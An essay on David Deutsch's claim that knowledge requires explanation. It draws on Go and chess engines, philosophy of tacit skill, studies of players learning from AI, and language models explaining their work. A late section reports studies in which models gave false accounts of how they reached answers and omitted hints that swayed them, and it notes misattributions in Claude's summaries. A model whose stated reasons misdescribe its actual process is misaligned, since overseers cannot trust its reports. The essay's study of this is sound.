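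Understanding capture doesn't make a person reliable either. Wu notes that fights in which two groups race to capture each other can be so complicated that professionals get them wrong even after a lifetime of study. But people can learn quickly from a mistake when somebody can explain it. Tseng and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo's developers can't explain the defense to the network, so they have to train it on more games.

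## The case for competence without explanation

Go programs can misjudge large rings of stones and still beat almost everyone. A critic of Deutsch could accept that explanation gives knowledge more reach and still say that he undervalues skill that nobody can explain. Philosophers have argued, mostly without game programs in mind, that such skill is a kind of knowledge, that it can justify beliefs, and that people can understand things without an explanation. Professional Go players also seem to have improved since they began studying with programs that give no explanations, which is a practical argument for valuing unexplained skill.

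### Knowing how to play

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that people don't need to consult a theory of what to do before they can act intelligently. People can consult a theory well or badly. If doing it well required consulting another theory, that would require a third, and nobody could start. Ryle concluded that knowing *how* to do something does not depend on knowing *that* certain things are true.

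In his 1946 paper *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle describes a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. A self-taught program is the reverse case, since it plays superbly but cannot state any maxims.

Some philosophers think that know-how is knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of moving is a way to ride one, and grasps this fact practically. If they are right, crediting a program with know-how is as hard as crediting it with belief.

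Ryle's account of skill gives only doubtful support for calling the program intelligent. He pointed out that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time. In his account, a skilful person is ready to notice and correct lapses, and keeps learning from each performance. AlphaZero did something like this during training, but its weights don't change once training ends, so losing to a trick doesn't make it any less likely to lose to the same trick again.

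Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the radius of the curve that restores balance is roughly

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5°, the radius is about 29 metres. At twice the speed it is about 117 metres. Cyclists steer more or less as the formula requires, but hardly any of them know it, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner to stay upright.

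Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, which is a more serious challenge to Deutsch than the bicycle example. A chess book may explain that a knight is strong on a square from which no enemy pawn can drive it away. The reader still has to judge how much this matters in a given position, and applying a second rule about when to use the first would take judgement too. So an explanation is useful only to someone who already has a lot of knowledge that isn't in it.

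Much of a grandmaster's skill is tacit. In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. The grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than weaker experts, but they considered better moves from the start. They could usually give reasons for a move, though nobody can be sure that those reasons first brought it to mind.

For this reason, REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post from a Dutch university project, draws too sharp a contrast between AlphaGo and human players. According to the post, AlphaGo's knowledge is "entirely implicit", while people can discuss and write down most of what they know about Go. People have written a lot about Go, but a reader could memorize all of it and still play like Ryle's pupil.

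Deutsch accepts that a lot of human knowledge is *inexplicit*, meaning that people can't put it into words. A fluent speaker's grasp of grammar is an example. But Deutsch can reply that people can criticise and change such knowledge without first stating it in full. Suppose a chess player has a vague dislike of exchanging a bishop for a knight. The player may notice that this feeling has led to several losses, try the exchange in practice games, and decide that the feeling is reliable only when few pawns block the centre.

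Explicit theory makes such criticism much easier. In *Knowledge Creation and The Human Race, Part 2*, a 2023 interview with Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, Deutsch contrasts the architect Christopher Wren with a master builder who could tell by eye how far apart pillars should stand. Wren could use Newtonian mechanics to work out the distance and to find fault with a design before anyone built it. Master builders with no such theory put up the great medieval cathedrals, but part of the vaulting at Beauvais, higher than any earlier Gothic vault, fell down in 1284.

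Being open to correction can't be the whole difference between the player and the program, because training corrected AlphaZero's policy too. The player in the example thought of the test and decided what would count as a fault, whereas AlphaZero's designers did both for it. That difference is real, but it concerns what the player could do with enough time. In a game with three minutes for all the moves, a grandmaster may play a brilliant move based on an intuition they have never examined. If that intuition is knowledge, then lacking an explanation at the moment of playing can't disqualify the program's strategy.

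The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of skill "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he credits both Darwin and Turing with discovering that it is possible. Natural selection can produce a wing without understanding flight, and a computer can do arithmetic without understanding numbers. Dennett also argues that there can be a reason for something without anyone having it in mind. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the reason is that it will get more food. The chick doesn't know this, and nobody else did until naturalists worked it out.

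Deutsch could agree with all of this, given what he says about genes. He and Dennett disagree about what comprehension is. Dennett thinks it is made of many competences and comes in degrees, so a network that looks a few moves ahead might comprehend a little. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations arrives all at once, and that a program without it comprehends nothing. Even so, Dennett worried that people would overestimate how much their new tools understand and hand over decisions the tools are not competent to make.

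### Trusting a reliable program

The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to consult computer programs during a game. Suppose Stockfish recommends that a player move a rook one square to the left. The player can't see the point, even after some thought, but plays the move because the program is nearly always right. The move is the best one. Did the player know that it was good?

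Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's answer would be that the player was at least justified in believing it. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018) they defend *computational reliabilism*, which extends to scientific simulations the reliabilist idea that a mostly accurate process justifies belief in its results. The person who relies on a simulation doesn't have to follow the steps, and perhaps nobody can. But there must be grounds for thinking the process reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four kinds, which apply quite easily to a chess program:

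- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check the code that generates moves by counting. From the starting position there are 20 possible first moves, 8,902 sequences of three moves and 197,281 of four, and a program that finds a different number has a bug. They can also compare the program's choices with an endgame tablebase.
- **Robustness.** The player can give Stockfish more time, or ask Leela, and see whether the recommendation stays the same.
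- **A history of successes and failures.** Stockfish has played a vast number of recorded games.
- **Expert judgement.** Programmers know how the search works, and grandmasters have studied the play.

None of these checks shows why the rook should move. People often reason the same way outside games. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) discusses AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart finds it fair to say that the program's record justifies believing that its next prediction is right, or at least nearly right.

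A good record doesn't show where a process will fail. Suppose that one position in a hundred is blocked, with the pawns locked together, and that a program finds a good move in 60 per cent of blocked positions and 99.9 per cent of the others. Its overall success rate is

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

A player who knows only that the program is right 99.5 per cent of the time will trust it just as much in a blocked position, where it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process behind each recommendation belongs to many types, such as "Stockfish choosing a move" and "Stockfish choosing a move in a blocked position", and these can have very different success rates.

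A reliabilist could keep separate records for different kinds of position just by counting, but somebody has to think of the categories first. Before Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo, nobody had a reason to keep a separate record for positions with large rings. Their attacking program found KataGo's weakness in these positions without explaining it, so finding failures doesn't always require an explanation either. People then described what the failures had in common, and that description let Pelrine exploit the same weakness in a different program.

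Deutsch has a more basic objection to relying on past success. In *The Fabric of Reality* he discusses Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects the farmer to keep feeding it because he always has, until the day he wrings its neck. Deutsch points out that the feeding supports the chicken's prediction only if it assumes something about why the farmer feeds it. If it had guessed that the farmer was fattening it for slaughter, the same meals would have led it to predict the opposite.

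This argument still allows that the correspondence player was sensible to trust Stockfish. We can explain why its success should continue, because the rules of chess won't change mid-game and the program looks further ahead than a person can. Without explaining the move itself, the player can explain the process that produced it. So reliabilism is right that someone can sensibly act on an unexplained recommendation, but an explanation of the process helps the player decide when to do so.

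Explanations don't show where they will fail either. Newton's theory of gravity explained the motions of the planets extremely well, and nothing in it suggested that it would be slightly wrong about Mercury. Deutsch would accept this, since he thinks that all knowledge contains errors and that nothing can justify a theory. But he can claim that when an explanation fails, people can ask which part of it is wrong.

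### Understanding without an explanation

Deutsch equates understanding with having explanatory knowledge. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton disagreed. In *Understanding without Explanation* (2009), he identified understanding with the benefits that an explanation brings, such as knowing what causes something or why it could not have been otherwise. A person can sometimes get these benefits without an explanation.

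One of Lipton's examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. From the Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. Someone who watches an orrery turn may see how this happens as the Earth overtakes Mars on the inside, but be unable to put it into words. Lipton takes an explanation to be something people can state to each other, so he thinks this person understands the motion but doesn't have an explanation of it.

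Lipton also discusses Galileo's argument that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. If heavier objects fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because they weigh more. The contradiction shows that the assumption must be false, without showing what makes objects fall as they do.

The board game Hex provides a similar argument. Players take turns placing pieces, a draw is impossible, and an extra piece on the board never hurts its owner. John Nash showed that the first player can force a win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy, pretending to be second. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Anyone who follows the argument understands that the first player must have a winning strategy, but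 doesn't learn what it is.

A chess player can use a program a little like an orrery. The player gets an evaluation of a position, moves one pawn back a square and sees how much the evaluation changes. After a few hundred such experiments, the player may have a good sense of what matters in that kind of position but still be unable to say much about it. Deutsch could reply that the player is guessing explanations, some of them inexplicit, and testing them. In that case, he and Lipton disagree mainly about whether an explanation has to be something a person can state. Both would credit the player, not the program, with the understanding.

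In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity, usually limits how much we can understand from a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. For example, an opaque network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help doctors understand the disease because there is already good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another opaque network, which guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, gave little understanding of the subject because there was far less evidence for any particular account of what it had detected.

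This argument seems to favour game programs. A weather model may leave out something important about real air, but a chess program plays real chess, because the rules define the game completely. If weak links to the world were the only obstacle, people should be able to learn a great deal from these programs.

Endgame tablebases suggest this is too optimistic. The link between a tablebase and chess is perfect, but the longest wins still baffle people because the game is so complex. Sullivan's claim is about models of things in the world, where evidence is often scarce, and it may well be true of most of them.

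Even in games, a network's evaluation is an estimate, and in most positions nobody can check it against the result of perfect play. The evaluation also predicts how the position would turn out between very strong opponents, which may not be what a player needs to know. A program may rate a position as equal when one side has to find six difficult moves in a row to survive, but between two people with little time left, that side is more likely to lose.

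### Whether professional players have improved

Whatever philosophers call the skill in these programs, it might make people better players. The best evidence comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. They asked KataGo for its own choice in every position and gave each human move a score:

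quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo estimates a 54 per cent chance of winning after its own move and 51 per cent after the professional's, the score is 97.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the public release of strong programs. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move *novel* if no earlier game in their records had begun with the same sequence of moves, up to and including that one. They then compared the quality of novel and non-novel moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The figures are percentage points of win rate, relative to non-novel moves before the change.

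| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals' novel moves used to be about 0.6 of a point worse on average than their other moves, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 worse. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as the others.

The paper's title gives novelty a larger role than these figures support. A game has at most one novel move by this definition, so that move directly accounts for only about 3 per cent of the total improvement over 60 moves. Novel moves may have helped indirectly by leading to positions that players handled better, but Shin and colleagues say this causal chain has yet to be established.

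Saving 0.6 of a point per move would be worth about 18 points by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved, since a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by a separate team (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), reached a similar conclusion. It compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals with a program's choices and found that the players' moves had improved significantly after such programs became publicly available.

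Both studies use a program to rate the play of people who have been studying with similar programs, so some of the measured improvement could come from players adopting the programs' preferences, including any mistaken ones. This probably isn't a large problem, since the programs are much stronger than people, but it makes the exact size of the gain uncertain.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, is much more sceptical. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the blogger thinks that Shin and colleagues' own data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. An earlier study gives this view some support. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals and found that they had improved over the first 50 moves of a game but not between moves 51 and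 140. Those middle moves include the stage where professionals fall furthest short of the program. So professionals seem to play the opening better than they used to, but then make errors about as large as before.

The positions they reach may also be harder. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fates of different groups and areas on the board depend on one another. Professional games since 2016 show more of this interdependence than earlier ones, and in balanced positions people's error rate rises steadily through the late middle game. But the increase in interdependence began after 2008, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with an earlier generation of Go programs, though given the timing, it could also have causes unrelated to AI.

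Lee Sedol is sure that players have improved. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*, reports that Lee, now retired, compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth. Lee thinks Go has shown that people's abilities rise quickly as they understand and learn from AI.

### Copying moves and learning reasons

Someone can play better with a program's help without learning anything. In September 2020 a thirteen-year-old professional secretly used a Go program in an online tournament game. Shin, Kim and Kim calculated that her first 50 moves were on average 1.02 points worse than the program's choices, compared with 2.35 in her other games. She was copying the program, so the improvement would have lasted only while it was running.

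A less extreme explanation is that players memorised a program's moves before the game. Shin and colleagues tested whether this could account for the general improvement. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of all the professional moves, and the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 per cent of games have left every known sequence by move 21. Players also responded better to opponents' departures from the program's recommendations, which nobody could have prepared for in detail.

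These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised sequences, but they don't show that players learned the reasons for their moves. A player can pick up a general habit from a program, such as invading corners early, and apply it in new positions without knowing why it works. Such a player would pass all of Shin and colleagues' tests.

Early corner invasions illustrate the difference. For decades, strong players avoided invading the corner beneath an opponent's stone at the start of the game because it gave the opponent a solid wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo and its successors often invaded anyway. Players worked out that the programs usually left out an exchange of moves along the edge that had ended the old sequence and strengthened the wall. A player who copied the invasion but added the old exchange from habit would miss much of the benefit. Knowing the reason also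 lets a player judge when the exchange is worth making.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people learning from each other can't copy an idea by watching behaviour, because the behaviour doesn't show which of its features matter. The observer has to guess the idea behind it. This account fits AlphaGo well, since its moves didn't show which parts of a sequence were important.

The 2020 study's results are roughly what we would expect from this account. After AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, professionals could study its published games, but their moves hardly improved for the next nineteen months. They improved after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared, followed by similar programs and teaching tools. Players could then try any move in any position, see the program's reply and see how the estimated chance of winning changed.

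The programs supplied more moves and more numbers but no reasons, so Shin, Kim and Kim overstate what the programs offered when they conclude that people learn from an AI's "reasoning process" and not merely from its actions. But players could now ask the program questions and use it to test their own guesses, much as Deutsch's engineers could use the oracle in place of experiments. The new tools also provided far more examples than AlphaGo's published games, and the larger number may also have helped.

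Some Korean professionals were doing military service when the tools became available and couldn't train with them. Their play showed no improvement over the same period, which makes it more likely that access to the programs caused the other players' improvement. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers presumably had less time for any kind of practice.

Openings provide stronger evidence of copying. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, which players had refined over centuries. They counted 80,952 different sequences in games from 2003 to 2021, defining a sequence as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. After a strong program became public in February 2017, the old favourites quickly disappeared. The sequence that became most popular had almost never been played before, and its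 share rose to 18.7 per cent. Standard sequences are supposed to be fair to both players, and by the program's estimates the new favourites were fairer than the old ones.

Variety fell at the same time. The share of the four most common sequences rose to 37 per cent, from between 8 and 13 per cent in each earlier year. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from an even choice among 200 sequences to an even choice among 20. Players also spent less time thinking about these moves and more on later ones, as we would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

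The best players changed the most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8 per cent of those chosen by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those chosen by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the program doesn't explain its choices, so only a very skilled player can see why they are good and how to follow them up. That is plausible, but the best players may instead prepare harder and memorise more. The study recorded only which sequences people played, so it can't show how well they understood them.

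Agreement with a program is therefore poor evidence of how someone learned. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals replicating AI's suggestions in daily training, and mentions that Shin Jin-seo chooses the same move as AI more than 37 per cent of the time. But in Shin and colleagues' data, professionals since 1950 chose KataGo's move about 40 per cent of the time, and most of those games were played before any strong program existed. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a good player will often agree with a strong program because both have found the right move.

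Shin Jin-seo seems to have found in his match against KataGo that imitating AI has limits. According to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he won his two games by returning to his own style instead. Two games are too few to show that he won because of this change.

In chess, amateurs have used programs as coaches for much longer. After a game, the program marks the moves at which the evaluation dropped, and the player can try an alternative and see how the program responds. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studied 3,000 players on Lichess who had played at least one game against a computer. Players who analysed their losses to computers went on to play more accurately, even against other people, so they had learned more than how to beat a particular machine. However, the players chose whether to analyse a game, and those who study their defeats might have improved anyway.

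A program can show a player that a move was a mistake, and often which reply punishes it. The player still has to work out why, as the grandmasters did when Schut and colleagues showed them AlphaZero's lines. A human coach might point out the faulty idea, but none is strong enough to correct the best players in the world. For those players, a program that is nearly always right but never gives a reason may be the best teacher available.

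### How much depends on the word "knowledge"

Much of this dispute disappears once people define "knowledge". By Deutsch's definition, a trained network can contain knowledge of how to play. Someone who reserves the word for justified true belief may say that the player who trusts the network knows something, but the network doesn't. Someone who means understanding will say that neither knows why the network's move is good. These people could agree about everything the program does and the player can say.

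They could also agree that the program's skill is valuable. Nothing in Deutsch's view prevents a player from taking Stockfish's advice or training with KataGo. His interview with Ravikant and Hall includes a warning against rejecting something because nobody can explain it. Johannes Kepler worked out that the planets move in ellipses but couldn't explain why to Galileo's satisfaction. As Deutsch tells it, Galileo therefore rejected the ellipses and kept to circles. Kepler was right, and Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity.

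The remaining disagreement is about whether enough competence eventually amounts to understanding. If Dennett is right that comprehension is built from competences, there may be no particular point at which a program starts to understand a game, and further training could lead it to understanding by small steps. For Deutsch, a program that only gets better at choosing moves gets no closer to understanding them, because producing an explanation is a different kind of achievement. He also values explanations for more than their usefulness. In the same interview he says that finding good explanations helps people make discoveries, but that "discovering them is what the whole thing is about".

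Professional Go players improved by questioning programs that didn't explain their moves, which shows how useful competence without explanation can be. But the players chose the questions and came up with any explanations themselves, so the evidence from Go doesn't settle this disagreement.

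## Programs that state their reasons

The Go professionals had to work out reasons for themselves because KataGo gives only moves and numbers. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will give reasons for almost anything in fluent prose. This is a problem for the test that Deutsch suggested to TNO in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. He said that a human champion can write a book about winning the title and a chess program can't. Anyone can now give a language model the moves of a match and get a book about it the same day.

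### What the book was meant to detect

Such a book by a champion is good evidence that the champion understood the games, because it is hard to see where else the contents could have come from. But a language model has trained on a huge amount of chess writing, so it can produce the sentences that usually go with a kingside attack whether or not they are true of the attack being described.

Deutsch had partly anticipated the problem. Later in the same interview, Werkhoven asked whether AI could ever explain itself in a way that people understand. Deutsch said it could, and that a program that diagnoses cancer might report which X-ray it used and what it detected there. But he thought this would be a step away from AGI, since the program still couldn't suggest that there was a new disease and explain how it develops, as a doctor could. So even in 2022 a program didn't pass merely by giving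 reasons for its output, because the book mattered as a sign that its author had created an explanation.

In *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview from when GPT-4 was new, Naval asked Deutsch whether language models have any understanding. Deutsch answered, "No, none," though he used ChatGPT many times a day and found it extremely useful. He added that the models don't understand even what they have just said. He complained that a model could give an encyclopedia definition of multiplication and then fail to multiply when told to follow the definition. He had also asked for a picture of Socrates with the young Plato. The program drew Plato as a bare-chested wrestler, and it still didn't draw him clothed after three or four more requests.

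Those failures are out of date, but the complaint suggests a better version of the book test. Someone who understands a statement can apply it to other cases. If the book says that a sacrifice worked because the enemy king had no escape square, we can give the program that wrote it the same position with an escape square added and see whether it still recommends the sacrifice.

### Language models at the chessboard

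In early tests, the language models that played chess best explained their play the least. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that an OpenAI model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1750, the level of a good club player, although it made an illegal move in about one game in six. Acher gave it the moves so far in chess notation, and it continued the text without discussing the game.

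In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on written records of positions and moves and combined it with a search. The resulting system reached grandmaster strength. But the model outputs moves and evaluations, as AlphaZero does, so working with text doesn't make it any better at giving reasons.

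General-purpose language models reason in words before they move. Eight of them played a knockout chess tournament on Kaggle's Game Arena in August 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played like someone rated about 1200 and Grok like someone rated about 800. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost all its games because it kept proposing illegal moves. By February 2026, two of Google's Gemini 3 models led the site's chess rankings, and Google reported that their written reasoning used familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to how well the newest ones play.

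A weak chess player can still comment well on a game if a strong one supplies the moves. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2025) applied this principle in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*. They used probes to detect concepts such as king safety in a strong chess network, then selected the concepts that a given move changed most. They gave these and the network's assessment to a language model, which wrote the comment. Human judges found the comments accurate and informative, whereas a language model alone often describes threats that don't exist.

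### Explaining the move and explaining the choice

Suppose Stockfish moves a rook to an open file, and a language model comments that the rook is more active there. The comment may be true and useful to a pupil, but Stockfish may have chosen the move because its search found that every alternative loses a pawn nine moves later. The comment would then explain what is good about the position, but not why the program made the move. Kim and colleagues' system gets somewhat closer to the program because it draws on the network's internal activity, but a concept that can be read from that activity isn't necessarily one the network used.

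Even when the commentator is also the player, the two kinds of explanation often differ. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that the last digit is 5. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a good explanation of why the answer is 95 but a false account of how the model got there, presumably because the model learned how to explain addition from people's writing and learned separately how to do it.

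Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also leave out what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time.

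None of these experiments involved chess, but a chess version would be easy to run. A researcher could change the board so that a model's stated reason no longer applies, and see whether the model changes its move. The researcher could also leave the board alone and alter the written reasoning. If the model wrote that the knight was pinned, and it plays the same move after the researcher replaces that sentence with its opposite, the sentence probably did not affect the choice.

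Human champions would not always pass either. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who saw the familiar solution said they were looking for a faster one, but eye tracking showed them still looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar one. Deutsch can't have meant the book test to require a completely true account of how the author chose each move, because nobody would pass it. A champion's book is valuable mostly because it explains the chess, and readers can check that explanation for themselves.

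### Altman's question

Deutsch agreed to a more demanding version of the test in September 2025. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. His host asked about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by putting Deutsch on a live link from Oxford.

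Altman described a hypothetical future model, which he called GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum physics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including the problems it had been thinking about and why it decided to work on that one. In the version quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*, Altman added that all this would still look like the output of a language model. He asked Deutsch whether such a model would be an AGI. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

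Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. The worry is natural under most definitions of AGI, but not under Deutsch's. If the ability to create explanations arrives all at once, one clear case is enough to show that a model has it.

Deutsch put more weight on the story in a later comment, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He wrote that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than mechanically turning motivations into actions, or prompts into output. The writer of the 2022 book only had to explain how the title was won, but GPT-8 would also have to explain why it wanted to win it, and having been asked to wouldn't be a sufficient reason.

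This makes the problem with stated reasons worse. A language model can easily produce a moving story about a lifelong interest in gravity, because its training data includes many scientists' memoirs. Deutsch's "yes" makes sense only if the story is true, and somebody would have to check it against a record of what the model did.

In another 2025 conversation, on *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the company Sana, Deutsch was asked what would count as a sign that AGI was near. He said the sign would be a book or paper, not anything in the machine. It would give a theory of what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. He called language models "almost the opposite" of AGI, but said they let him write about twice as fast.

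This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Altman, who described only a machine and its output. Perhaps Deutsch means that nobody will build an AGI without first having the theory, but that a new explanation of gravity with a true story behind it would show that someone had done so. If so, he could be wrong that the theory must come first and still be right about what such an explanation would show.

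### A counterexample that anyone can check

Nobody has used a language model to solve quantum gravity. In 2026, however, AI solved some very hard problems in mathematics, and some of the solutions came with much more explanation than others.

The Jacobian conjecture is about *polynomial maps*, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example is

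(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The polynomial map (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes the map (x, y) → (x + y², y). The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample takes little more than school algebra. We calculate the determinant, then find two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been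 highly unlikely to find it.

A formula of this kind is like a winning move from an endgame tablebase. It settles the question, and someone can verify it without learning why such a map exists or how anybody could have thought of it. Tao wrote his explanation after the conjecture was disproved, much as grandmasters explained AlphaZero's moves after it had played them.

### A story taken from the logs

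In August 2026 Anthropic announced a result that came with a far fuller account. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude raised that proven minimum to 67.2 per cent.

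Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about sixty copies of itself. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement.

Claude then wrote something close to the book that Deutsch said a program couldn't write. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's history of its own research. Claude compiled it from the logs, and no person wrote or edited any of the text. The history includes an unusually frank account of dead ends, reporting that thirty of the sixty launches were attempts on the hypothesis that either led nowhere or went unused.

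The main line of the story follows Popper's schema quite closely. The copy in charge, which the history calls the coordinator, guessed that a mathematical object called the Weil form would show how many zeros lie off the line. The form has positive and negative directions, like a saddle that curves up one way and down another, and each pair of zeros off the line should add exactly one negative direction. If Claude could limit the number of negative directions using only facts about primes, it would also limit the number of zeros off the line.

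The copy that received this idea tested it and found that it failed. In the version of the form that could be calculated from primes, the number of negative directions was always zero, which revealed nothing about the zeros. So it turned the idea round and counted the positive directions. In a long stretch of the line, call the total number of zeros *N*, the number of different zeros on the line *A*, the number of stray pairs *B*, and the number of positive directions *P*. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive direction, and so does each stray pair, but a stray pair uses up two zeros:

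P ≤ A + B

N ≥ A + 2B

Together these give

A ≥ 2P − N

The copy worked out from the primes that *P* is at least about three quarters of *N*. At least half of the zeros must therefore lie on the line, a proportion that already beat the record.

The coordinator told Sumner, "my prior is that it's wrong". It named the two steps it most suspected and sent the argument to three more copies. It told them to find the error and gave them no access to one another's reports. One of them found a real gap and proposed a repair. Later, when Sumner asked for two thirds, the coordinator's instructions steered another copy towards a method that didn't work. That copy ran experiments that contradicted a premise of the instructions, and found a different inequality that worked.

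In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch says that people know how to use the failure of a bold guess to make a better one, and that existing systems can't do this. The step from negative to positive directions looks like a plain case of using a failure in this way, because the instructions contained the failed idea but not its replacement.

The way the copies worked makes it easier than usual to check whether the reasons in this history are the real ones. A copy could see only its written instructions and the files they listed. When those instructions include the coordinator's reason for trying something, the copy got the idea from that text, so Claude can't have made the reason up afterwards. It is harder to tell where an idea first came from. Before the coordinator thought of using negative directions, it had read a list of old failures that included something similar, and we can't tell from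 the logs whether the list prompted the idea.

The logs also revealed two errors in Claude's later summaries, where the coordinator credited the wrong copy, once for the repair and once for a simplification. A history based on those summaries would have read well but been partly false. A language model asked to explain a chess game usually has even less evidence to work from, unless someone has recorded what it considered before each move.

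The paper on the result credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with posing the problem. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians take responsibility for communicating the argument, and they wrote a concise version for experts. They were shortening and clarifying an argument that Claude had already stated, whereas Schut's grandmasters had only moves to work from.

### A proof without a readable explanation

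Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out in August that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who had studied Claude's result, released a proof he had found with Claude.

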